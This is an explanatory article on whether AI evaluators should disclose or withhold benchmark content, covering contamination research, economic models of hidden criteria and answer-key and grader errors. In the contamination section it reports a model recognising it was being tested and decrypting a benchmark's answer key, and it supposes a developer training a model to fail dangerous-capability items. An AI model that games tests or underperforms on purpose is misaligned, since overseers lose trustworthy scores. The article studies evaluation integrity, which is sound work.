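# Disclosing AI Evaluation Data and Keeping Tests Secret

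## The parts of an AI test and who may see them

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a product built on one. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades its answers and reports a score. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators reuse to compare models. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and businesses use them to choose one. Governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

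People who rely on a score have good reason to want to see the test, since the answer key may contain mistakes or the grading may be careless. Evaluators still keep many tests secret, because a developer that has the questions can train its model on them, which raises the score whether or not the model has improved. Disputes over whether to disclose "the test" are hard to follow, partly because a test has several parts and the two sides may mean different ones.

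### One test from first draft to published score

In this invented example, a government evaluator wants to know whether a new language model could give a beginner expert-level help with virology experiments. The evaluator runs the test according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a real guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

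The evaluator first writes down the ability it wants to measure, called the construct, which in this example is finding the fault in a failed virology experiment. It then hires biologists to write 200 tasks. In 120 of them, the model picks the cause from a list, and in the other 80 it explains the cause in its own words. The biologists also write an answer key with the right option or a reference solution for each task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so a second biologist checks every task and the evaluator fixes or drops the ambiguous ones.

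The next part is the grader, which decides whether an answer passes. It can be a program, a person or another AI model. A short program can mark the 120 multiple-choice tasks. For the 80 written answers, the evaluator uses a second language model to compare each answer with a rubric, which lists what a passing answer must contain. Such graders make mistakes, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check them against human judgements on a representative sample.

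Before the run, the evaluator sets a threshold, the score at which it will treat the model as possibly dangerous. It uses the 60% threshold from a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. In that example, 60% is the score of novices with undergraduate science training. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more is weak evidence that the model has the skill, so it needs further testing.

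The model now attempts each task once, though evaluators often run several attempts, or trials, because a model's answers vary. It passes 96 of the 120 multiple-choice tasks (80%) and 28 of the 80 written ones (35%). Its overall score is 124 out of 200, or 62%, which is above the threshold. If the evaluator had given the two formats equal weight, the score would have been 57.5%, which is below it. The score also depends on chance. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from about 55% to 68%.

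Finally, the evaluator publishes a report with the score, the exact version of the model and a description of the method. A reader who has only the 62% score cannot tell how close the verdict was.

### Content, design, thresholds and results

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Content is what the evaluator uses to produce a score: the tasks, the answer key and the scoring rules. Design is the account of what the test should measure and how the evaluator built it, plus the evidence that it measures what it should. In the virology example, the 200 tasks are content, and a study showing that practising virologists outscore students would be part of the design.

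They propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. If the design were also secret, a benchmark sold as a test of general intelligence might consist mostly of programming questions, and outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing the design helps developers somewhat, since they learn which skill to train. But a developer that trains its model broadly in virology troubleshooting changes the model's ability itself, rather than just teaching it 200 answers.

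The formula that combines the marks into one score is harder to classify as content or design. Truong and colleagues define it as content and point to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its ranking formula is public and fixed, so developers can optimise for it. Yet when they argue for public design, they list scoring criteria and methods among the things to publish. The virology test suggests that publishing the formula is usually better, because the formula reveals no question and without it a reader cannot see that a different weighting would have reversed the verdict.

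Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make nearly the same distinction under other names. Item-level transparency means revealing the questions, while procedural transparency covers the method, the governance of the benchmark, the credentials of the people who wrote it and the checks for leaks. In their mathematical model, item-level transparency reduces a benchmark's validity and procedural transparency increases it. Both effects follow from assumptions built into the model, so it sets out the argument clearly but is not evidence for it.

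The rule that attaches a consequence to a score, such as "at 60% or more, test further", is often confused with a test's content and design. (Truong and colleagues use the phrase "decision rule" for something else, the matching of answers to the key.) An evaluator can publish a threshold without revealing any task, and McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the results. A threshold can also be hidden, or not yet set. The difference matters because, as Truong and colleagues point out, a developer who knows that a secret threshold exists can try to guess it.

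The other part of a test is the results, which range from a single percentage to a transcript, the complete record of an attempt. For each model in one of its testing programmes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) promises to display the name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. It can do this without releasing any questions. But transcripts normally include the task, so publishing all of them also publishes the test.

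### Recipients and times

Public disclosure means release to anyone, including every developer. A narrower disclosure goes to a single recipient. That may be a regulator, which has legal powers to demand material or act on a score, or an auditor, who examines the test independently and in confidence. Under auditor-only access, named auditors may inspect the content, but the public and the developer may not.

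It is hard to keep a test secret from the developer of the model being tested. In a held-out test, which NIST calls "sequestered", the evaluator keeps the content from the developers of the models it scores. But the evaluator must send the questions to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record them. Sometimes a contract gives a developer the questions. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics that the research organisation Epoch AI built and that was announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it was to receive only the problems. Since an update in June 2026, Epoch AI has listed 338 problems, only 12 of which are public.

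Partial release of this kind is common enough to be categorized. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) classifies benchmarks as public, public without the answers, private but open to researchers, or private and closed.

An evaluator separately chooses whether to release material before the test, after it, after retirement (when the evaluator has stopped using the test) or never. Before the test, it can also publish a commitment, a short code computed from a file, and later use the code to prove that nobody has changed the file. It can instead place the content in escrow with a neutral holder, who may release it only on conditions fixed in advance.

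For the invented virology test, all of the following would count as disclosing the test:

| What the evaluator releases | To whom | When | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks, the key and the rubrics | Public | Before the test | Look for errors, or train a model on the answers |
| The design | Public | Before the test | Judge whether the test measures the right skill |
| The 60% threshold | Public | Before the test | Check later that the line did not move |
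| Three tasks with dangerous details blacked out | Public | After the test | Judge the format and difficulty |
| Tasks, key and all graded answers | Auditor | After the test | Regrade the answers and recompute the 62% |
| Transcripts of selected answers | Developer | After the test | Fix weaknesses, or learn the questions |
| The score and its uncertainty | Regulator | After the test | Decide whether to require more testing |
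| All 200 tasks and the key | Public | After retirement | Check old scores |

### Reasons for withholding content

Evaluators have four main reasons for keeping content back. Each applies to different recipients, and some expire while others do not.

The most common reason to keep test questions secret is to protect the score from gaming and contamination. Gaming means changing a test score without changing the ability or safety that the test should measure. Contamination means that test content, or close copies of it, gets into a model's training data. This can happen by accident because developers gather training text from the web in bulk. There is good evidence that exposed tests lose value, which is a reason to keep questions from developers, and therefore from the public. It is not a reason to withhold them from an auditor who can keep them secret, and it no longer applies once the evaluator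 retires the test.

Some test content stays dangerous even after the test is retired. A biology task may describe how to make a virus more harmful, and a cyber task may contain a working attack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest two remedies. A report can print a sample task with major parts blacked out, provided that readers can still see how complex it is. If details are too sensitive to print at all, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

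A test may also contain trade secrets, either because a company sells it as a product or because its protocol may reveal a developer's own methods. Ownership can also restrict what others may disclose. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Such a term protects the owner's property, but it does little to keep the scores trustworthy when the owner's own models are among those tested.

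The last reason is the cost of new questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a set of unsolved research problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. The problems are public, but Epoch charges for access to the checking programs, because problems take a lot of labour to write and each one that somebody solves drops out of the benchmark. Esposito and Zhang express the general difficulty in a formula. The power of a question to tell strong models apart is

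d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become a target for training. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A question with z = 0.8 therefore keeps only a fifth of its power, and its replacement has to be harder if the models have improved in the meantime.

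Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises at an increasing rate with difficulty. Their evidence is indirect. On micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation work, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Those figures cover many kinds of expert work, not the price of a test question. Still, cost is the only one of the four reasons that a larger budget could remove.

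### The Canadian guidance of 2026

On July 8, 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, published advice on these choices in a blog post titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* The advice is not binding, but it is part of a series by members of NAAIMES. (The institute abbreviates its name to CAISI, but "CAISI" more often refers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

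The Institute treats openness as the default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It adds that expectations should be in proportion to the system's risk and likely impact.

It then names three kinds of material to withhold, and suggests what to offer instead:

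- For datasets with safety-critical contents, such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks, evaluators should describe how they created and validated the data, and perhaps supply made-up examples.
- Findings from adversarial testing, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, could serve as a manual for attackers. Evaluators can send these securely to the developer or to government institutes, and give the public only a general description.
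- Where publication risks contamination, evaluators should hold back part of the test set. They can then compare a model's scores on the public and hidden parts, and a gap between the two may reveal contamination.

Trade secrets and the cost of replacement are not on the list.

The level of detail also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results, but nothing that would aid misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix their models.

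Some test questions should be kept secret, although Britain's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), called the post "a case for maximum transparency". The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test set reduces the risk substantially. It leaves open how large that proportion should be and how much to tell developers, who have the best use for detailed findings but are also best placed to train on them.

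## Why evaluators keep tests secret

The most common reason for secrecy, protecting the score, is an argument with three premises:

1. When developers have a test's content, scores can change while the models' abilities stay the same.
2. Nobody can reliably detect that change or correct for it.
3. Decisions about safety rest on the scores.

The conclusion is that evaluators must withhold the content. It also depends on the unstated assumption that withholding the content prevents the change. There is evidence for all of this, but it supports a narrower kind of secrecy than evaluators sometimes claim.

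### How exposure changes a score

Contamination is often accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it can happen. A web crawler may collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that keep the structure of its questions. Developers may also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a smaller, selected dataset that contains questions much like the benchmark's.

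Test questions can end up in training data even when developers try to filter them out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team had filtered its data to remove test questions, and it has since fixed the error.

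A developer can also deliberately add test items to a model's training data to climb a leaderboard. Training on similar tasks is milder and hardly cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes it from leakage and other wrongful practices, but shows that it still distorts comparisons. Once the researchers adjusted for it, older and newer models showed the same relation between scale and accuracy. Keeping questions secret offers little protection against this kind of training, because a developer needs only the published test design to know which tasks to train on.

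A model with web access may also recognise a published benchmark during the test and look for the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts online, and its answers are on the web in encrypted form. According to a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model detected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

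Leaked answers raised the BrowseComp scores of two Claude models only slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check found 11 problems that the model, running as several agents, had solved by unintended means. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved 8 of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 5 of them on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Looking up answers during a test is easier to catch than training on them, because it leaves a record in the transcript, but Anthropic's original check still missed all 22 cases.

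### Inflated and suppressed scores

Suppose that a model can solve 30% of the tasks of the kind that a test samples. Half of the test's items were in its training data, and it solves 95% of those. Its score is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

which is more than twice its true success rate. A business that chose the model on this score would be disappointed. If the test were for a dangerous ability, with a threshold of 50%, the evaluator would raise a false alarm.

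On a dangerous-capability test, though, the developer gains from a low score, which may spare it extra safeguards or a delayed release. Suppose that the true success rate is 60%, and that the developer has obtained half the items and trained the model to fail them, so that it solves only 5% of those. The score is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%

and the model falls below the 50% threshold although it belongs above it. The developer doesn't even need half the items. Each additional 1% of items that it knows lowers the score by 0.55 points, so a little over 18% of them is enough.

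Accidental contamination gives a model answers, so it normally raises scores. Suppressing a result takes intent, as when Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test. Keeping a dangerous-capability test secret therefore helps prevent two kinds of error. Accidental contamination would mainly cause false alarms, while a dishonest developer could use knowledge of the test to make a dangerous model appear safe, which is much worse. The contamination studies described below measure only the first kind of error, because the researchers trained or tested models for higher scores.

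### Measurements of contamination

Test questions are common in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches large collections of web text for exact word sequences. In one such collection, DCLM-baseline, the tool flagged contamination in 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and in 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. A single newer crawl, from January 2025, had lower rates on most benchmarks, probably because DCLM-baseline draws on a decade of crawls.

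Exact matching misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model everything needed to solve it. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that did the same job with different variable names and comments.

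Researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, including all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. For each test item, software found the closest passages and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The true rate for CodeForces is probably higher, because the model missed some duplicates that people had identified by hand and the researchers didn't search most of the training data.

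The easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. This fits Esposito and Zhang's point about contamination that easy items circulate widely, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings, so mostly the hardest questions in an old benchmark remain informative. Tests of dangerous abilities consist largely of hard, specialist questions, so accidental exposure should affect them less than it affects a school-level maths test.

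To measure how much contamination changes a score, researchers have to contaminate a model themselves, because finding a question in the data doesn't show that it had an effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained only on clean data, while the other was also trained on half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. The contaminated version scored 47.2% on average, against 38.4% for the clean version. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the difference was 7.4 points. These effects are far smaller than the 32.5 points in the invented ability test, where the model almost always solved the items it had seen.

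Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such gains are limited to the leaked questions. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 66.0% before fine-tuning to 87.9% on the half it had seen and 87.3% on the half it had not, after training on exact copies. Reworded copies had about the same effect. But the model did no better on True Detective, a related benchmark, which suggests that it had learned how to answer MuSR questions rather than how to reason better in general. That evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 scores barely above chance on True Detective, so its score might not reflect a real improvement in reasoning.

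In those experiments the copies made up all the training material, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore used the MBPP search to estimate the natural rate, about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. To apply this rate to MuSR, they mixed 500 reworded copies of 125 items into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this data, three small models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the half of the test they had not seen than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data had got worse.

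Results for the other benchmarks were less clear. Reworded copies hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one set lowered the score by more than 8 points. On MBPP they raised accuracy on unseen items by 7.2 points, but they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned some programming. Exposure can therefore change a model's ability as well as its score, and the first premise is false for the part of the gain that comes from improved ability.

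An older experiment shows that strong models may be hardly affected. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, an equivalent set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. They tried to match the difficulty of the original set. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about four problems from either set.

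The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. Yet the leading models of the time showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues think that a model that reasons well enough can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they think the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Phi-2, a weaker model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

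GSM1k, a test of school arithmetic, was kept private, with a commitment to release it in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different lineages reached 95%. Contamination matters most when a test is near the limit of what models can do, and school arithmetic would soon be easy for them.

### Public image tests that survived long use

Machine-learning researchers worried about overused tests long before language models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the classical advice to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end of the analysis. Researchers who instead try many models on the same test and keep the best may overfit to the test, which means selecting models that suit those particular items by luck.

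Researchers ignored the advice for years and little went wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet, which at first looks like strong evidence of overfitting.

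To find the cause, they divided the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L(S) is a model's error rate on the old test and L(S′) is its error rate on the new one. L(D) and L(D′) are the error rates it would have on unlimited images of the old and new kinds. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of image, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction.

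The newest models lost the least accuracy. This is evidence against tuning as the cause, since these models came after the most years of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning were to blame. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost as well as they had on the original ImageNet test.

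Competitions gave a cleaner comparison. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, divides each test into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and their scores on the other decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the top entries, the difference in accuracy was typically below 1%. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or tests that the hosts had not split at random.

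*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one explanation for why reusing a test set can do less harm than expected. Good models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them is less likely to produce a score inflated by luck than testing a hundred unrelated models.

These findings are good evidence against secrecy as a remedy for researchers who merely tune their models to a score. They are much weaker evidence about language models, which train on web text that can contain test questions together with their answers. Image researchers worked with a fixed training set that was separate from the test, and information about the test reached a model mainly through its scores. Repeated scoring can leak information to language models in the same way. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises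 the older arrangement as "Anything goes on the training set", a rule that works only if the training set doesn't contain the test.

Kaggle also withheld the correct answers from contestants, so the competitions mostly show that a test with hidden answers can remain reliable after thousands of submissions, which supports held-out tests. An earlier replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), found no overfitting either and named language modelling as a task researchers still had to check.

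The image studies raise a difficulty for thresholds. A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing the best of several models, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes from earlier research that inflated scores don't necessarily reorder a leaderboard. But a threshold depends on the scores themselves. On ImageNet, slightly harder pictures changed scores by 11 points or more without any gaming, about as much as contamination changed the MuSR scores, and keeping a test secret can't prevent changes caused by its difficulty.

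### Detecting and correcting the change

Developers try to remove test questions before training, but their filters catch few reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the duplicates that they had confirmed through filters that developers describe in their reports on GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. No single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

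Detecting contamination after training is also unreliable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no method that works consistently across kinds of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Wang and colleagues tried ten methods on models they had deliberately contaminated, and under some conditions most did little better than guessing. This matters when choosing between keeping tests secret and banning training on them, since an evaluator can't enforce a ban if it can't detect breaches.

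Correcting a score is harder still. If k is the share of items that the model knows, r its success rate on those and p its true success rate, then the score is

s = k × r + (1 − k) × p

and an evaluator can recover p only if it knows k and r. Take the score of 62.5% from the ability test, with r at 95%. If half the items leaked, the true rate is 30%. If a quarter leaked, it is 51.7%, and if none did, it is 62.5%. The evaluator sees the same score in all three cases.

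Even the developer may not know whether contamination has raised a model's benchmark score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that contamination looks like ordinary improvement in the training measurements, because in both cases the model makes fewer errors on its training data and the benchmark score goes up. Telling the two apart requires a separate measurement, using either question variants that the evaluator has withheld or new questions written after the developer collected its data.

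GSM1k was such a measurement. It shows that the second premise is too strong, because an evaluator with fresh, comparable questions can detect an inflated score and estimate by how much it is inflated. To do this, the evaluator needs to keep some content secret, but not the whole test.

But this comparison can miss the effect of exposure when the hidden questions closely resemble the public ones. In the MuSR experiment, an evaluator using the Canadian AI Safety Institute's check for a gap between public and hidden scores would have compared 87.9% with 87.3% and seen no problem, although both had risen by more than 21 points. GSM1k may likewise understate how much exposure to GSM8K helped, because its questions imitate the original so closely. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a score on a different benchmark from the same field, where the model does well above chance. If only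 the score on the original benchmark has risen, the gain is suspect.

### How far safety decisions rest on scores

Test scores are only one input to the decisions that matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was capable enough at autonomous AI research to require AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of safeguards under the company's policy. It had set thresholds on benchmark tasks in advance, and scores below them would have ruled out Level 4. The model roughly reached the thresholds. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on an employee survey, and it released the model under Level 3. For other risks, it already used experts who try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

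Leaked test questions don't affect a staff survey, but the staff work for the company that wants to release the model, and Anthropic itself called such assessments difficult and subjective. Still, a leaked test does less harm when a regulator has several kinds of evidence.

The benchmark would have settled the question if the model had scored well below the thresholds, because in a procedure like this a high score leads to more scrutiny and a low one ends it. The third premise is therefore most accurate for low scores on dangerous-capability tests, which are the scores a dishonest developer would want to produce. On a test of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, a high score is reassuring, so even accidental contamination makes the model look safer than it is.

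### What economic models of hidden criteria show

Secrecy also changes what developers do, which the three premises leave out. Economists have studied this effect in other settings. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts Jeremy Bentham's 1830 argument that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. Truong and colleagues use modern versions of this idea to support private test content, although the models they rely on most involve surprisingly little secrecy.

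In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) consider applicants who can pay to raise a single number, such as an admissions score, without becoming better qualified. The evaluator publishes its rule first and the applicants respond. In one example the number runs from 1 to 100, everyone at 50 or above is qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the cut-off is 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 will pay to reach it. Raising the cut-off to 52 keeps them out, but the qualified applicants at 50 and 51 then have to buy points. With one applicant at each number, those two together spend as much as one acceptance is worth.

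The evaluator could instead publish a lottery that accepts applicants who score 49 with a probability of one third, those who score 50 with a probability of two thirds, and everyone who scores 51 or more. An extra point never raises the chance of acceptance enough to justify the effort, so nobody tries to gain one. The lottery makes two thirds of a mistake on average. Braverman and Garg subtract the wasted effort of qualified applicants from accuracy, and by that measure the lottery loses less than the cut-off at 52.

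The applicants know the rule here, but not the outcome of the draw. Braverman and Garg reject hiding the rule itself as "not a practical solution", because information leaks over time and people increasingly demand transparency. Their result requires the evaluator to keep using the lottery as promised. Once nobody is gaming, the evaluator could judge more accurately by switching to a cut-off at 50, and applicants who foresaw this would start gaming again. The model also assumes that effort never improves the applicant, but practice on programming problems apparently did improve Olmo 3.

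Ederer and colleagues model someone who divides effort between two tasks and privately knows which is easier. An AI developer, for example, might divide its effort between making a model more accurate and making it harder to misuse. If the evaluator publishes fixed weights for the two tasks, the developer puts too much effort into the easier one. The evaluator can instead announce two possible sets of weights and pick one at random. A developer that fears the draw will favor the harder task then works on both.

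This uncertainty is a disadvantage for the developer, and the evaluator has to compensate for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the developer has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if it doesn't mind risk much, or if the evaluator has little need for balanced effort. The condition about risk is doubtful for large AI companies, which can enter many models and publicise the best. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

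For AI tests, the two models support disclosing what the test covers and how the evaluator will draw the tasks, while keeping the drawn tasks secret. They don't show that hiding a fixed rule helps, and Truong and colleagues cite two other models in which it causes problems. In one, by Ghalme and colleagues (2021), hiding the rule can make the evaluator's judgements less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what the people it judges believe the rule to be. In the other, by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), people pool their past results to work out the hidden rule, and groups with better information improve more. A fixed secret test could similarly favour established developers, who have more past scores to learn from than newcomers do.

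## What cannot be checked when a test is secret

Keeping a test from developers usually means keeping it from critics too. The argument for disclosing test content has four premises:

1. Tests contain errors and biases.
2. The people who make tests, or pay for them, have an interest in the results.
3. People bound by a result are entitled to contest it.
4. Outsiders find faults that insiders miss.

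All four premises are well supported, but they require different kinds of disclosure. The first doesn't require publication, because an independent examiner with access to the content can find errors. The second requires the evaluator to publish who paid for the test and who has seen it, which doesn't reveal any questions. The third requires access for the person contesting a result, or at least for that person's expert. Only the fourth requires public release, because nobody knows beforehand which outsider will spot the fault.

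### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a public benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, released it in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers did not expect reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind an answer.

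FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed mistakes in the answer key. It then checked the questions using human reviewers and AI, and found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers then ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Both sides had a stake in the result, since mistakes in the key lowered the scores of FutureHouse's agents and the organisers were defending their own benchmark. Even 15.4% is high for a test that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

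A larger review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question up to eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The reviewers accepted only 668 questions as first published. They repaired another 1,143, which had faults in the question, the answer or the worked solution, and could not settle the remaining 689.

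On the revised benchmark, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. On questions that had a faulty statement or answer, they gained 30 to 40 points. These figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of the questions had such a fault, which is close to the other estimates. But Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as evidence when they revised the answer key. Reviewers who see those answers may be swayed by them, so part of the gain may not come from correcting errors.

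A wrong key usually lowers scores. Suppose that a share e of the questions has a wrong answer in the key, and that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer. Its score is then

s = p × (1 − e)

where p is the share of questions that it really answers correctly. With e at 18%, a model that deserves 70% gets 57.4%. On the invented virology test, that would put a possibly dangerous model below the 60% threshold. The evaluator had borrowed that threshold from elsewhere. If it had given novices the same test and used their score, the faulty key would have lowered both scores in the same proportion and the mistake would largely have cancelled out.

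### Faulty graders and SWE-bench Verified

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, can also go wrong in the grader. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for building such tests, and used it to examine existing ones. They found errors that changed measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms:

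- τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Its reliance on trivial checks overstated performance by 38%.
- SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from the answers, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything.
- OSWorld, a test of general computer use, understated performance in its web-browser section by 28%, because websites had changed and the grader was still looking for the old page elements.

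Outsiders can find some of these faults without seeing the tasks. If a secret test lets them submit agents, they can submit one that does nothing, and a score above zero shows that the grader is broken. Other faults can be found only by comparing a task with its grader, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to change the code. Tests the model does not see then check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove bad tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

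In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of checks required a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentioned, so working solutions with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features outside the description. One task described a single bug, but its checks also tested fixes for two others.

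There are 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who relied only on the descriptions might therefore score no higher than about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit could not show how often the checks accept bad solutions. Zhu and colleagues had already criticised the benchmark on this point in July 2025, reporting that it had too few checks.

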